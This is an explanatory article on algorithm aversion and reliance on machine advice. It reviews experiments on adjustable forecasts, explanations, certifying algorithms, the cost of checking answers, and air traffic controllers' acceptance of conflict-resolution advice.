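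de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this endless hesitation occurs whenever the share of cases that need action is at or below a certain level, which is about 16% in the example. Above that level, the expert eventually becomes certain that the better machine is better. Safety inspections often look for rare faults, so they are likely to be on the wrong side of the line.

If the machine is worse than the expert, the expert learns this when few cases need action, but may become convinced that the machine is better when many do. In the example, this could happen when more than about 52% of parts are flawed. Most flags would then be correct even from a poor machine, and an inspector who followed it would never see the flaws it missed.

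Judging a better machine's errors too harshly can lead a hesitant expert to reject it. With these numbers, an inspector who counted each of its errors as more than about 2.4 errors would end up certain that the better machine was worse. The same harshness can also keep an expert from trusting a machine that is in fact worse. Giving one's own opinion somewhat too much weight in each decision does not change the long-run results, provided the expert would still defer to the machine if sure it was better.

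### How far the model applies

The results assume that the machine's accuracy never changes, that the expert never acts just to learn something, and that the expert's errors are independent of the machine's given the true state of the part. They also assume that the expert knows their own accuracy, how common flaws are and how accurate each kind of machine would be. In practice, the inspector would eventually hear about some missed flaws when a part breaks, but would still not credit the machine for correct all-clears.

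The expert in the model also wrongly treats unopened parts as uninformative. The better machine flags 95 parts in 1,000 and the worse one 220, so the expert could soon tell which machine it was by counting the flags. de Véricourt and Gurkan show that the failures disappear if the expert draws the right conclusions from unverified cases, or always learns the true condition of every part. The first remedy is harder for a real inspector, who probably doesn't know how many flags a good machine should raise.

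Even people who learn perfectly from what they see can end up with a wrong belief, because tests cost money and at some point it makes sense to stop testing. *Rationally Biased Learning* describes a decision-maker who weighs the cost of each further trial against what they might learn from it.

*Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) proves that if the bad outcome is unlikely, this person either keeps testing forever and learns its true probability, or stops and overestimates it. An engineer who gives up on a program after a few early failures may be in the second case. Stopping may have been reasonable given the cost of more trials, but the engineer would then keep thinking the program is worse than it is.

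### A worked inspection example

A more selective inspector with the same machine might open a part only if the machine flags it and it also looks flawed to them. The machine flags 95 of the 1,000 parts. The inspector opens 30 of these, and all 30 are flawed.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and opened | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Flagged but overridden | 15 | 50 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 900 | 905 |

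Every part the inspector has opened was flawed, so they have no reason to doubt their own eye. To them, the machine seems to have raised 65 false alarms and found no flaw they would have missed. In fact, 15 of those 65 parts were flawed, but the inspector overrode the machine and never opened them. If the inspector counts all 65 as errors, only 32% of the machine's flags appear correct, when the true figure is 47%. The machine flagged 90% of the flawed parts, while the inspector caught 60%.

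More experience of this kind will only make the inspector more confident, because another 1,000 parts would produce another 30 successes and 65 apparent false alarms.

Opening a random sample of the 65 overridden parts would break the pattern. Fifteen of them (23%) are flawed, so a sample of 20 would contain four or five flawed parts on average, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 600. If the inspector found five, the best estimate for all 65 would be about 16 flawed parts. The sample has to be random because an inspector who chose the most suspicious-looking parts would overestimate the flaw rate, and one who chose the easiest to open might underestimate it.

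The sample would also show that the inspector was right about most of the overridden parts, since 50 of the 65 were sound. Opening all 65 would have meant 50 needless openings to find 15 flaws, so the overrides were a mistake if missing a flaw is more than about 3.3 times as bad as opening a part needlessly. That is almost certainly the case for a part whose failure could injure someone.

Checking a sample of overridden flags can't reveal the five flaws the machine missed, because those are among the 905 parts it didn't flag. The inspector would have to open about 180 of those parts to expect to find one flaw. It would take less work to run parts with known flaws past the machine and see which it misses, provided that those flaws resemble the ones that occur in production.

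## Whether explanations and adjustable predictions increase use

Opening overridden parts and testing a machine on known flaws both take time and money. Two cheaper ways to encourage experts to use a machine are to show them how it reached its output and to let them change the output. Seeing the reasons allows a reason check. Letting experts change the output isn't a check, because it gives them no new evidence about whether the output is right, but in experiments it has increased use much more than explanations have.

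### The power to make small changes

Dietvorst and colleagues tested adjustable forecasts in four experiments, published in 2018 as *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. In the first, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentiles of 20 real high-school students on a standardised maths test. The participants and a statistical model used the same nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and region. Participants knew that the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

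Before starting, most participants had to choose either the model's forecasts or their own for all 20 students. The researchers varied how much people could change the model's forecasts if they chose them. The second experiment repeated this online with the airline task, and the third used the maths task to test tighter limits on changes. The table shows the share of people who chose the model.

| Changes allowed | Maths test, laboratory | Airline ranks, online | Maths test, online |
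|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% | 47% |
| Up to 10 percentiles per forecast (5 ranks for airlines) | 76% | 75% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles per forecast | – | – | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles per forecast | – | – | 68% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 77% | – |

Cutting the limit on adjustments from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to people's use of the algorithm. People who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5 on average, and those who could move it by up to 2 moved it by 1.3.

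On the maths task, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors than people who couldn't, because more of them used it. A tight limit also caps the damage. If people can move a forecast by at most *k*, then

final error ≤ model's error + *k*

If people could change each forecast by at most 2 percentiles, the model's average error could rise from 17.5 percentiles to no more than 19.5. In the fourth experiment, people who chose to rely on their own forecasts were off by an average of 24.5 percentiles.

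Letting people change half the forecasts by any amount was just as popular but riskier for accuracy. In the airline experiment, people with this option were no more accurate than people who could change nothing. Those who chose the model moved the changeable forecasts by about 4.2 ranks on average, nearly as much as the model's average error of 4.3.

The fourth experiment tested whether being able to adjust a model's forecasts also makes people react less strongly to errors. 818 people each made ten forecasts. Some had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, some could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and the rest could adjust them freely. They then learned their average error and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Only the people who had used the model unchanged became significantly less satisfied with their method and less confident in it. In the next round, 12% of them chose the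 unchanged model, compared with 30% of those who had been able to adjust it. One possible reason is that people who adjusted the forecasts saw the errors as partly their own.

A tight limit on adjustments is a serious drawback when the expert has information that the machine lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments to forecasts reduced errors but their small ones did not help. A limit of 2 percentiles would allow only the small adjustments. If the engineer knows that a pump is about to carry gritty water and needs to cut the forecast by 40 days, being allowed to cut it by two would help little.

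In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used the same maths task to examine the adjustments themselves. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, chose between estimates from a model and from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66% of the time when they could not change the estimates, and 7 percentage points more often when they could change them freely.

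But the changes made the final forecasts slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 percentiles to 18.0. People changed 60% of the estimates that were off by 26 percentiles or more and 64% of the better ones, and they moved the bad estimates less when they did change them. This isn't very surprising, because they saw only the facts that the model had already used and received no feedback. In Dietvorst and colleagues' maths experiments, being able to adjust the model had improved accuracy because it led people away from their own, worse forecasts. In Zurich the alternative was as good as the model, so no such gain could offset the harm from the adjustments.

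People may also use an algorithm more when they can influence its inputs. Kawaguchi, in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, reports a field experiment at a drinks vending-machine business, where workers were generally reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which products to stock. They became more willing when the algorithm took their sales forecasts into account. The workers may have had information about their sites that the algorithm lacked, in which case their forecasts could also have improved the advice.

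### Seeing how the model works

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the 2018 test with a model whose workings people could see. It predicted how many bikes customers would rent in a given hour, from six facts about the weather and the time:

predicted rentals = base + *f*₁(temperature) + *f*₂(humidity) + … + *f*₆(time of day)

Each *f* is a curve that shows how much one fact adds to the prediction or takes away from it. Suppose the base is 190 bikes, the evening rush adds 200, warm weather adds 60, rain takes away 120, and the other facts make no difference. The prediction is then 330. Nothing else enters the calculation, so plots of the six curves explain the model completely.

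About half of the 280 online participants saw these plots. Separately, the researchers varied whether people who used the model had to accept its predictions, could change each one by up to 50 bikes, or could use them freely. Everyone made 20 predictions for money and knew that the model was off by 80 bikes on average.

Letting people change the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes raised the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%. Showing them the plots raised it only from 60.2% to 63.9%, which could easily be due to chance. Only 180 people made this choice, so the true effect of the plots could be anywhere from a fall of about 11 percentage points to a rise of about 18.

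The average errors, in bikes, were:

| Changes allowed | Plots hidden | Plots shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 137.0 | 121.6 |
| Up to 50 bikes | 113.4 | 105.8 |
| Any | 102.7 | 96.6 |

Letting people adjust the predictions clearly reduced errors. People who saw the plots did a little better in every row, perhaps because they learned from them how weather and time affect demand. But this difference too could be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect such a small effect reliably. Even the people who could use the predictions freely did worse on average than the model alone. Still, 68 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions.

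The plots gave participants only a weak way to check the model's reasoning. Participants saw them once, before they knew they would have to decide whether to use the model, and the plots didn't show why the model made a particular prediction for a particular hour. Bohlen and colleagues also didn't measure whether people studied the plots. Trained users such as air traffic controllers might benefit more from an explanation than online participants did.

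### Overruling a model one understands

Understanding a model may make experts use it less. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment at Tapestry, the company behind Coach and Kate Spade, with the allocators who decide how many of each product to send to each store.

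According to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, allocators received recommendations based on a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales for half of the decisions. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and information such as promotions and holidays. Allocators could easily follow the weighted average but not the machine-learning model.

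They accepted more of the machine-learning model's recommendations than the simple model's. Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer sales and less revenue.

The researchers call their main explanation "overconfident troubleshooting". Suppose a store sold 2 handbags three weeks ago, 4 the week after and 9 last week, and the simple model gives these weeks weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. It recommends sending

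0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.1, or about 6 handbags

An allocator who had planned to send 3 sees that last week's sales pushed the recommendation up, decides that a coach party must have bought most of the 9 sold, and sends 3 after all. The story may be true, but the allocator has no evidence for it and could invent a similar one for almost any recommendation. Inventing one is much harder when the model draws on 16 weeks of data in ways nobody can easily trace.

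This explanation comes from 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions, and it fits what they said about inventing accounts of how the model's inputs led to its outputs. But the models also differed in other ways. Allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model, and the researchers attribute its acceptance to this combined with its opacity. It also used more information than the three-week average, which an allocator could reasonably distrust just before Christmas. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a simple, visible model can meet resistance than that explaining a given model reduces its use. Bohlen and colleagues compared use of the same model with and without an explanation, and found no clear effect in either direction.

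### Other ways to increase use

Involving colleagues at Tapestry fits a broader pattern. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was small, at 0.23. If responses follow a bell curve, someone who had received one of these interventions would be more favourable to the machine than someone who hadn't about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

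Changing the setting in which people use the machine worked best, with an average effect of 0.55, or about 65% on the same scale. The researchers consider two approaches especially promising: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither gives an expert direct evidence of the machine's accuracy, so both could also increase use of an inaccurate machine.

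A machine could also abstain from giving advice on some decisions, usually with the aim of staying silent when it is unsure. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to abstention by giving 455 people eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. One group had an AI that always gave advice. The other group's AI gave none on two of the first six decisions, and its users had read that it would advise when its input was likely to help. In fact, the researchers chose the two decisions at random and made sure that all the advice was sound, so that any difference would come from the experience of abstention, not better advice.

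Both groups then received advice on the last two decisions. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, those with the abstaining AI accepted this advice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those whose AI always advised. Among everyone else, those with the abstaining AI accepted it slightly less often (68.1% against 73.4%), but that gap could be due to chance.

Abstention seems to have stopped the self-rated experts from tiring of the advice. When their first answer was wrong, their acceptance of the AI's advice fell from 56.7% early on to 41.4% later if the AI always advised, but rose from 60.6% to 67.2% with the abstaining AI. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constantly weighing advice is hard work for people who trust their own judgement, and self-rated experts reported about 20% less mental effort with the abstaining AI. However, the researchers estimate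 that the reduced effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

These people weren't necessarily experts. Their self-ratings predicted how they responded to abstention, but their actual accuracy did not. Abstention might help professionals in another way if the machine abstained when it was actually uncertain. The radiologists who read chest X-rays, for example, might have done better without a prediction when the machine's probability was middling. But a machine can give a confident wrong answer about a kind of crack that was missing from its training data. An inspector who expects it to abstain whenever it might be wrong could be less prepared for such an error.

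### Explanations that persuade people of wrong answers

Most of these studies treat greater use as a success, which makes sense when the machine is better than its users and they have nothing to add. In safety-critical work, which outputs people accept matters more than how many. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 240 people, who judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs and technical specifications. The advice was right 75% of the time.

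Some participants saw written explanations, and these people made better decisions. But they improved by following the advice more often in general, without getting any better at telling good advice from bad. An inspector who decides whether to accept a machine's "crack" or "no crack" could improve in the same way:

accuracy = *p* × *F* + (1 − *p*) × *O*

Here *p* is the share of the machine's verdicts that are right, *F* is how often the inspector follows a right verdict, and *O* is how often the inspector overrides a wrong one. Suppose *p* is 75%, and an explanation makes the inspector 10 percentage points more likely to follow any verdict, right or wrong:

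| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right verdicts (*F*) | 70% | 80% |
| Overrides wrong verdicts (*O*) | 50% | 40% |
| Under-reliance, share of all cases | 22.5% | 15% |
| Over-reliance, share of all cases | 12.5% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 70% |

Accuracy rises even though the inspector now catches fewer of the machine's mistakes. If accepting a wrong verdict does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the explanation has made inspections worse. If the machine were right only 40% of the time, the same explanation would reduce accuracy from 58% to 56%.

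Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants what the system had concluded from the photographs and the specifications separately. People followed the advice more when the two conclusions agreed, but when the conclusions disagreed, people behaved much as they would have without seeing them. The researchers had selected the cars so that agreement was unrelated to accuracy. Participants couldn't have known this, and in many systems agreement suggests that the advice is accurate. But anyone who trusts the advice more when the conclusions agree should also trust it less when they disagree.

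Longer explanations can have a similar effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling which were right. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with no experience of AI often abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, most often when the explanation was in text (73.3% of the time). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched 51.0% of the time across all kinds of explanation. The researchers did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

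### What a reason check can tell an expert

An explanation is most useful to someone who knows something about the case that the machine may have left out. Suppose a program forecasts that a bridge will last another 20 years, and the explanation shows that the program assumed light traffic. An engineer who knows that a quarry will open nearby next year can see that the bridge probably won't last that long. Without the explanation, the engineer wouldn't know whether the program had already allowed for the quarry.

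Knowing the algorithm's inputs helped people in the earlier experiment on private information. The people who predicted bike rentals had no private information that the plots could help them use, which may be one reason the plots had so little effect.

Explanations can also expose bad reasoning. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. A reader can spot a contradiction without already knowing the answer.

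But an explanation can misrepresent the machine. A popular method called SHAP gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) argues that people can read the result as a statement of cause, such as "because traffic is light, the bridge will last", although it doesn't faithfully represent the algorithm. An engineer who relied on such an explanation to correct the forecast for the quarry's lorries might correct it by the wrong amount. The plots in the bike experiment avoid this problem because they show exactly how the model calculates. Yet even if a plot shows exactly how a model relates traffic to cracking, the model can still be wrong about bridges made from a different steel.

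Checking the machine's reasons also can't establish whether the expert's objection is better than those reasons. The Tapestry allocators had reasons for overruling the simple model, but the stores sold less. An expert learns more from an explanation that lets them check the answer itself, such as the position of a crack that an inspector can measure.

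## Checking a machine's answer before acting on it

Some answers are much easier to test than to find. Suppose a program computes the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the largest whole number that divides both. It outputs 18, together with an equation:

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

Anyone can confirm with a little arithmetic that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, without knowing how the program found it. Since 252 = 14 × 18 and 198 = 11 × 18, 18 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18, so it can't be larger than 18.

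A faulty program couldn't pass this test with a wrong answer. Suppose it output 9, which also divides both numbers. To pass, it would need whole numbers *x* and *y* for which 252*x* + 198*y* = 9. There are none, because the left side is always a multiple of 18.

Checking an answer instead of finding one saves more work when the problem is harder. Suppose an engineer has to give each of 50 radio masts one of three frequencies, so that no two neighbouring masts share one. There are 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible assignments, and as the number of masts grows, every known method becomes impractically slow on some networks. To check a proposed assignment, the engineer only has to compare each pair of neighbours once. But if a program reports that no valid assignment exists, there may be no short way to confirm it.

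### Programs that prove their answers

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys algorithms that produce a "witness" with every output, an easily checked proof that the output is correct. The equation above is a witness. A person or a much simpler program checks the witness, and the user discards the answer if the check fails. The user doesn't have to trust the original program or know how it works. Mehlhorn points out in slides of the same title that the program's owner could even keep it secret and publish only the checker.

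Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted this approach after an embarrassing bug. From 1991 their software library, LEDA, included a program that tested whether a network could be drawn on a flat surface without lines crossing. A circuit designer might use it to check whether all the connections will fit on one layer. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the program had classified as impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing that had no crossings. They needed several days to find the bug.

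The program used a method that mathematicians had proved correct, but the programmer implemented it incorrectly. According to McConnell and colleagues, users accepted the program's verdicts partly because of that proof. Checking the program's reasoning would have been misleading, because the reasoning was sound even though the output was wrong.

Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should prove its answers. When a network can be drawn without crossings, LEDA's program supplies the layout. When it can't, the program points to a part of the network that prevents this, such as three houses that each need a line to the same three utilities. The user only has to understand why that part can't be drawn without crossings. The first version to do this was much slower than the original, but they later developed one about as fast. Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow report in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*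 (2019) that by 2010 nobody had found an error in any of LEDA's network algorithms for several years, despite heavy use.

McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms. These algorithms work on problems where a correct answer is exactly defined, but many of an engineer's questions have no such definition.

### Explanations that make checking easier

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the machine's answer. They judge success by whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone.

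Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In 24 of them, the explanation didn't let people verify the answer. The combination fell short of the standard in 21 of these, and in the other three it met the standard with or without the explanation. In all five comparisons where the explanation did allow verification, the combination met the standard. The pattern is clear, but they decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, and five successes are not many.

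Highlighting the text that supports a program's answer lets readers check the answer in only some tasks. If a program answers "Ulm" when asked where Einstein was born and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can see that the answer is right. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights some praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, which may call the film terrible. An explanation that exposes bad reasoning may not help much either, because the answer could still be right and the reader has to solve the problem from scratch to find out.

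When checking is perfect and free, even a poor machine is useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly and a machine that gets only 10% right. The person accepts the machine's answer if the check confirms it, and otherwise works alone:

accuracy = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

A person who has only this machine's record to go on should ignore the machine. If the person can check its answer before acting on it, the record no longer matters, and neither does how harshly people may judge a machine's past mistakes.

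### How the effort of checking affects reliance

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people check more when checking is easier. In five experiments, 731 online workers decided which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some saw only the AI's choice of exit, while others also saw its route. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

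| What the researchers changed | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Drew the route on an easy or medium maze | No clear change |
| Drew the route on a hard maze | Fell |
| Gave the route as a list of moves ("left, up, right…") | No clear change |
| Coloured the route blue after it went through a wall | Fell to zero, among 15 people |
| Raised the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 | Fell |

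People seem to weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, which makes over-reliance look more like a choice than a fixed habit. Tracing the AI's route through an easy maze takes about as much work as solving the maze. On a hard maze, tracing takes much less work than solving, unless the route is given as a long list of moves.

Annotators in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) could also check the AI's answers at a glance. They accepted, rejected or corrected boxes it had drawn around faces. They did better than either people or the AI alone, and finished faster than people without the AI.

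The maze experiments are only indirect evidence about algorithm aversion, because they measured how often people accepted wrong answers, not how often they rejected right ones. They also made checking unusually easy, because a wrong answer could come with a route that went through a wall, and a real machine's mistakes are rarely that obvious.

### Newer tests

Something that looks like a way to check an answer can be quick to use because it makes the judgement for the user. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI had extracted from science articles. The researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could consult the whole article, a second saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation from another AI.

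| What people could consult | Time per correct judgement | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 60% | 2% |

The explanations saved the most time but led people to accept most of the wrong answers. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. The paragraphs let people judge the evidence themselves, but didn't always contain enough to confirm a right answer. People judged answers that summarised several parts of an article most accurately when they had the whole text.

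Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations helped people with logic questions but not with visual puzzles. They gave 80 people logic questions from a law-school admission test, with an AI whose answers were right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right. Those who also saw explanations from a language model got 72.5% right, more than the AI alone, but still corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors. In a similar experiment with visual puzzles, adding explanations to the AI's answers gave no further benefit. In another experiment, with 27 people, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate.

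One possible reason is that readers can test a written argument step by step, but to check a description of a visual pattern they have to search the picture again. However, Fok and Weld had argued that explanations of similar logic questions don't let people verify the answer, so either these explanations were easier to check or explanations can help in other ways. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) supports the second possibility. It reanalysed two earlier studies and found that explanations helped people detect deceptive texts but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because in the second task the explanations told people little they didn't already know.

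No published experiment seems to have varied how hard an answer is for domain experts to check. The closest is *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), in which factory workers looked for defective products and radiologists looked for lung lesions. Both groups did better when the AI explained its output than when it gave only a score, but the experiments didn't vary the effort of checking. Experts also don't always check carefully. *VArify* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which experts on knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) relied too much on wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams.

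### When a check is worth its cost

For an expert who would otherwise act on the machine's answer, a check pays on average when

error rate × share of errors caught × loss from an error > cost of checking

Suppose 2% of a program's circuit layouts have a serious fault, a check catches 90% of these faults, and manufacturing a faulty layout loses €100,000. The check is then worth

0.02 × 0.9 × €100,000 = €1,800

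per layout. If it caught only 40% of the faults, about the share of wrong answers that people caught with the AI explanations in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, it would be worth €800.

A check can be worth more to an expert who would otherwise reject the machine. Suppose each sound layout saves €5,000 compared with the engineer's usual design, and the check never rejects a sound one. Before subtracting the cost of the check, the average gains are:

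| What the engineer does | Average gain per layout |
|---|---|
| Rejects every layout | €0 |
| Uses every layout unchecked | 0.98 × €5,000 − 0.02 × €100,000 = €2,900 |
| Uses the layouts that pass | 0.98 × €5,000 − 0.002 × €100,000 = €4,700 |

The check is worth €1,800 to an engineer who would otherwise have used every layout, and €4,700 to one who would have rejected them all. If a faulty layout cost €300,000, an engineer who used the layouts unchecked would lose €1,100 on average, but one who used the check would still gain €4,300. Checking can therefore make it sensible to use a machine that an expert would otherwise be right to reject.

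Someone still has to estimate the error rate, which requires checking records. If only one layout in 1,000 were faulty, the original check would be worth €90. An inspector with a quota of parts to pass each hour also has a reason to check less than they should under the rule.

### A circuit layout, a crack and a forecast

Engineering answers differ greatly in what a check costs and when someone can make it.

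| Machine's output | Possible check | Main cost | When the result comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A circuit layout | Software compares spacing and connections with the design rules and the circuit diagram | Computer time | Before manufacture |
| A crack at a marked place in a weld | Ultrasound at that place, or cutting the weld open | An inspector's time, or the part | Before the part enters service |
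| No crack anywhere in the weld | A second inspection of the whole weld | More of an inspector's time | Before the part enters service |
| Another 20 years of life for a bridge | Waiting to see | Years, and possibly the bridge | Too late to act on |

Checking the layout is most like checking the greatest common divisor, because software can test the layout against written rules. But those tests show only that the layout works, not that it is the smallest possible.

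A crack warning is easier to check than an all-clear because the inspector knows where to look. But inspectors who check only the warnings never learn which cracks the machine missed.

Engineers can break the bridge forecast into shorter ones that they can check sooner. If the program also predicts how much each crack will grow in the next year, inspectors can measure the cracks and see whether they grew as predicted. Chance limits even this check, because a bridge that fails after 12 years might have had a bad forecast, or a good one followed by an exceptional flood. Fok and Weld make a similar point about predictions of human behaviour, where the available facts don't fully determine the outcome.

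If the maze results carry over to engineers, engineers should be most willing to use the layout program and least willing to rely on the bridge forecast, even if the two machines perform equally well.

### What a check can miss

A check tests only what someone specified. One LEDA program finds as many pairs as possible in a network, such as pairs of engineers who can work together. Its witness proves that no valid solution has more pairs. But the checker did not test whether each pair was allowed, so it could have approved a solution that paired people who couldn't work together. Researchers found the flaw when they tried to prove the checker correct. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes this work. Abdulaziz and colleagues write that the checker's developers had apparently taken this condition for granted. A circuit layout could likewise pass every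 test of spacing and connections and then overheat because nobody had set a temperature limit.

A check that relies on the expert's own judgement also brings back the expert's errors. In the earlier inspection example, an inspector who looked again at the 15 flawed parts they had wrongly dismissed would probably dismiss them again. Opening the parts or testing them with ultrasound would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the inspector's judgement. The Tapestry allocators had no such evidence when they checked the simple model's recommendations against their own stories about sales.

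Experts can also trust a machine too much by letting it check its own answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once while searching for information with a chatbot, but over-reliance persisted. Some used the chatbot to verify information instead of comparing several sources.

### Correct proofs and authors who can't explain them

In mathematics, software can check a proof one step at a time. Abdulaziz and colleagues describe how Isabelle, a widely used proof checker, does this. A small core of the program has to approve every step, so a bug elsewhere can make Isabelle reject a good proof but not accept a bad one. A checked proof therefore establishes that a theorem is correct, provided its formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

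Mathematicians also want to understand the result. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer-science conference, requires a video explanation with every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the conference introduced the requirement because AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The organisers worry that such authors couldn't answer basic questions at the conference.

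STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20- to 30-minute talk on the main ideas, the difficulties and why the results are interesting. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them has to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

STOC doesn't require computer-checked proofs, but its concern would remain even if every proof were certain to be correct. Engineers have a practical reason to share that concern. If a customer wants to change a circuit layout that has passed every test, someone needs to know which parts can be moved safely.

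## Studies of air traffic controllers, inspectors and design engineers

Air traffic controllers often have only seconds to check a machine's advice. They have to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft on course to come closer than that are said to be in conflict, and the controller tells one or both pilots to turn, change height or change speed. Several instructions usually work, so a controller who rejects a machine's solution in favour of another safe one hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

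### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Researchers on the European MUFASA project tested whether controllers would accept advice from a machine that resolved conflicts just as they did. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) reports the experiment, which involved 16 controllers from Shannon in Ireland. Twelve directed traffic between airports, one worked in a tower, and three were finishing their training.

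In the first week, the controllers resolved conflicts unaided in two-minute simulations. In the fourth week, they received advice that appeared to come from a program. Half of the advice was each controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, and the other half was a colleague's different but safe solution. The researchers had rotated the map and renamed the points where aircraft left it, and the controllers later said they hadn't recognised their own solutions.

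Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice. The researchers had told them that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred.

| Source of the advice | Accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own earlier solution | 75.0% | 4.9 seconds |
| Colleague's different solution | 56.6% | 5.9 seconds |

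Controllers therefore preferred advice that matched their own style, but they still rejected 64 of the 256 replays. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up project, gives the number as 61 (23.8%).

The controllers also accepted more advice in busy traffic (74.6%) than in quiet traffic (57.0%). Westin suggests that time pressure kept them from fully evaluating the advice. If so, they accepted more because they checked less, rather than because they trusted the advice more.

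### Inconsistency, dislike of advice or dislike of machines

A controller who rejects their own solution may dislike machines, may dislike advice from anyone, or may have changed their mind. The first experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations, because all the advice carried the same label. The controllers had also practised after recording their solutions, so some of the replays they rejected may have been early attempts they had since improved on.

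In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn followed this up with 14 Swedish controllers, five of them experienced and nine trainees.

The researchers attributed some of the advice they gave the experienced controllers to another controller and some to automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 pieces. This gives no sign that they disliked advice from machines, or advice in general, but because they accepted almost all of it, the experiment couldn't show which source they preferred. Two participants also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

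The evidence that controllers are inconsistent is better. All 14 controllers resolved the same conflict four times without help, and whether they were consistent depended on how closely the researchers compared their solutions. For example, seven always turned an aircraft to the right, but only three always turned the same aircraft. In a later analysis of all the project's simulations, Westin found that controllers kept to a broad plan, such as passing one aircraft behind the other, but varied the direction and size of the turn.

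A rough calculation shows how much inconsistency the original result would require. Controllers rejected about 43% of their colleagues' solutions. Suppose they rejected their own at the same rate when these no longer matched what they would do, and accepted all the others. To produce a 25% rejection rate, the share of replays that no longer matched would have to be

0.25 / 0.43 = 58%

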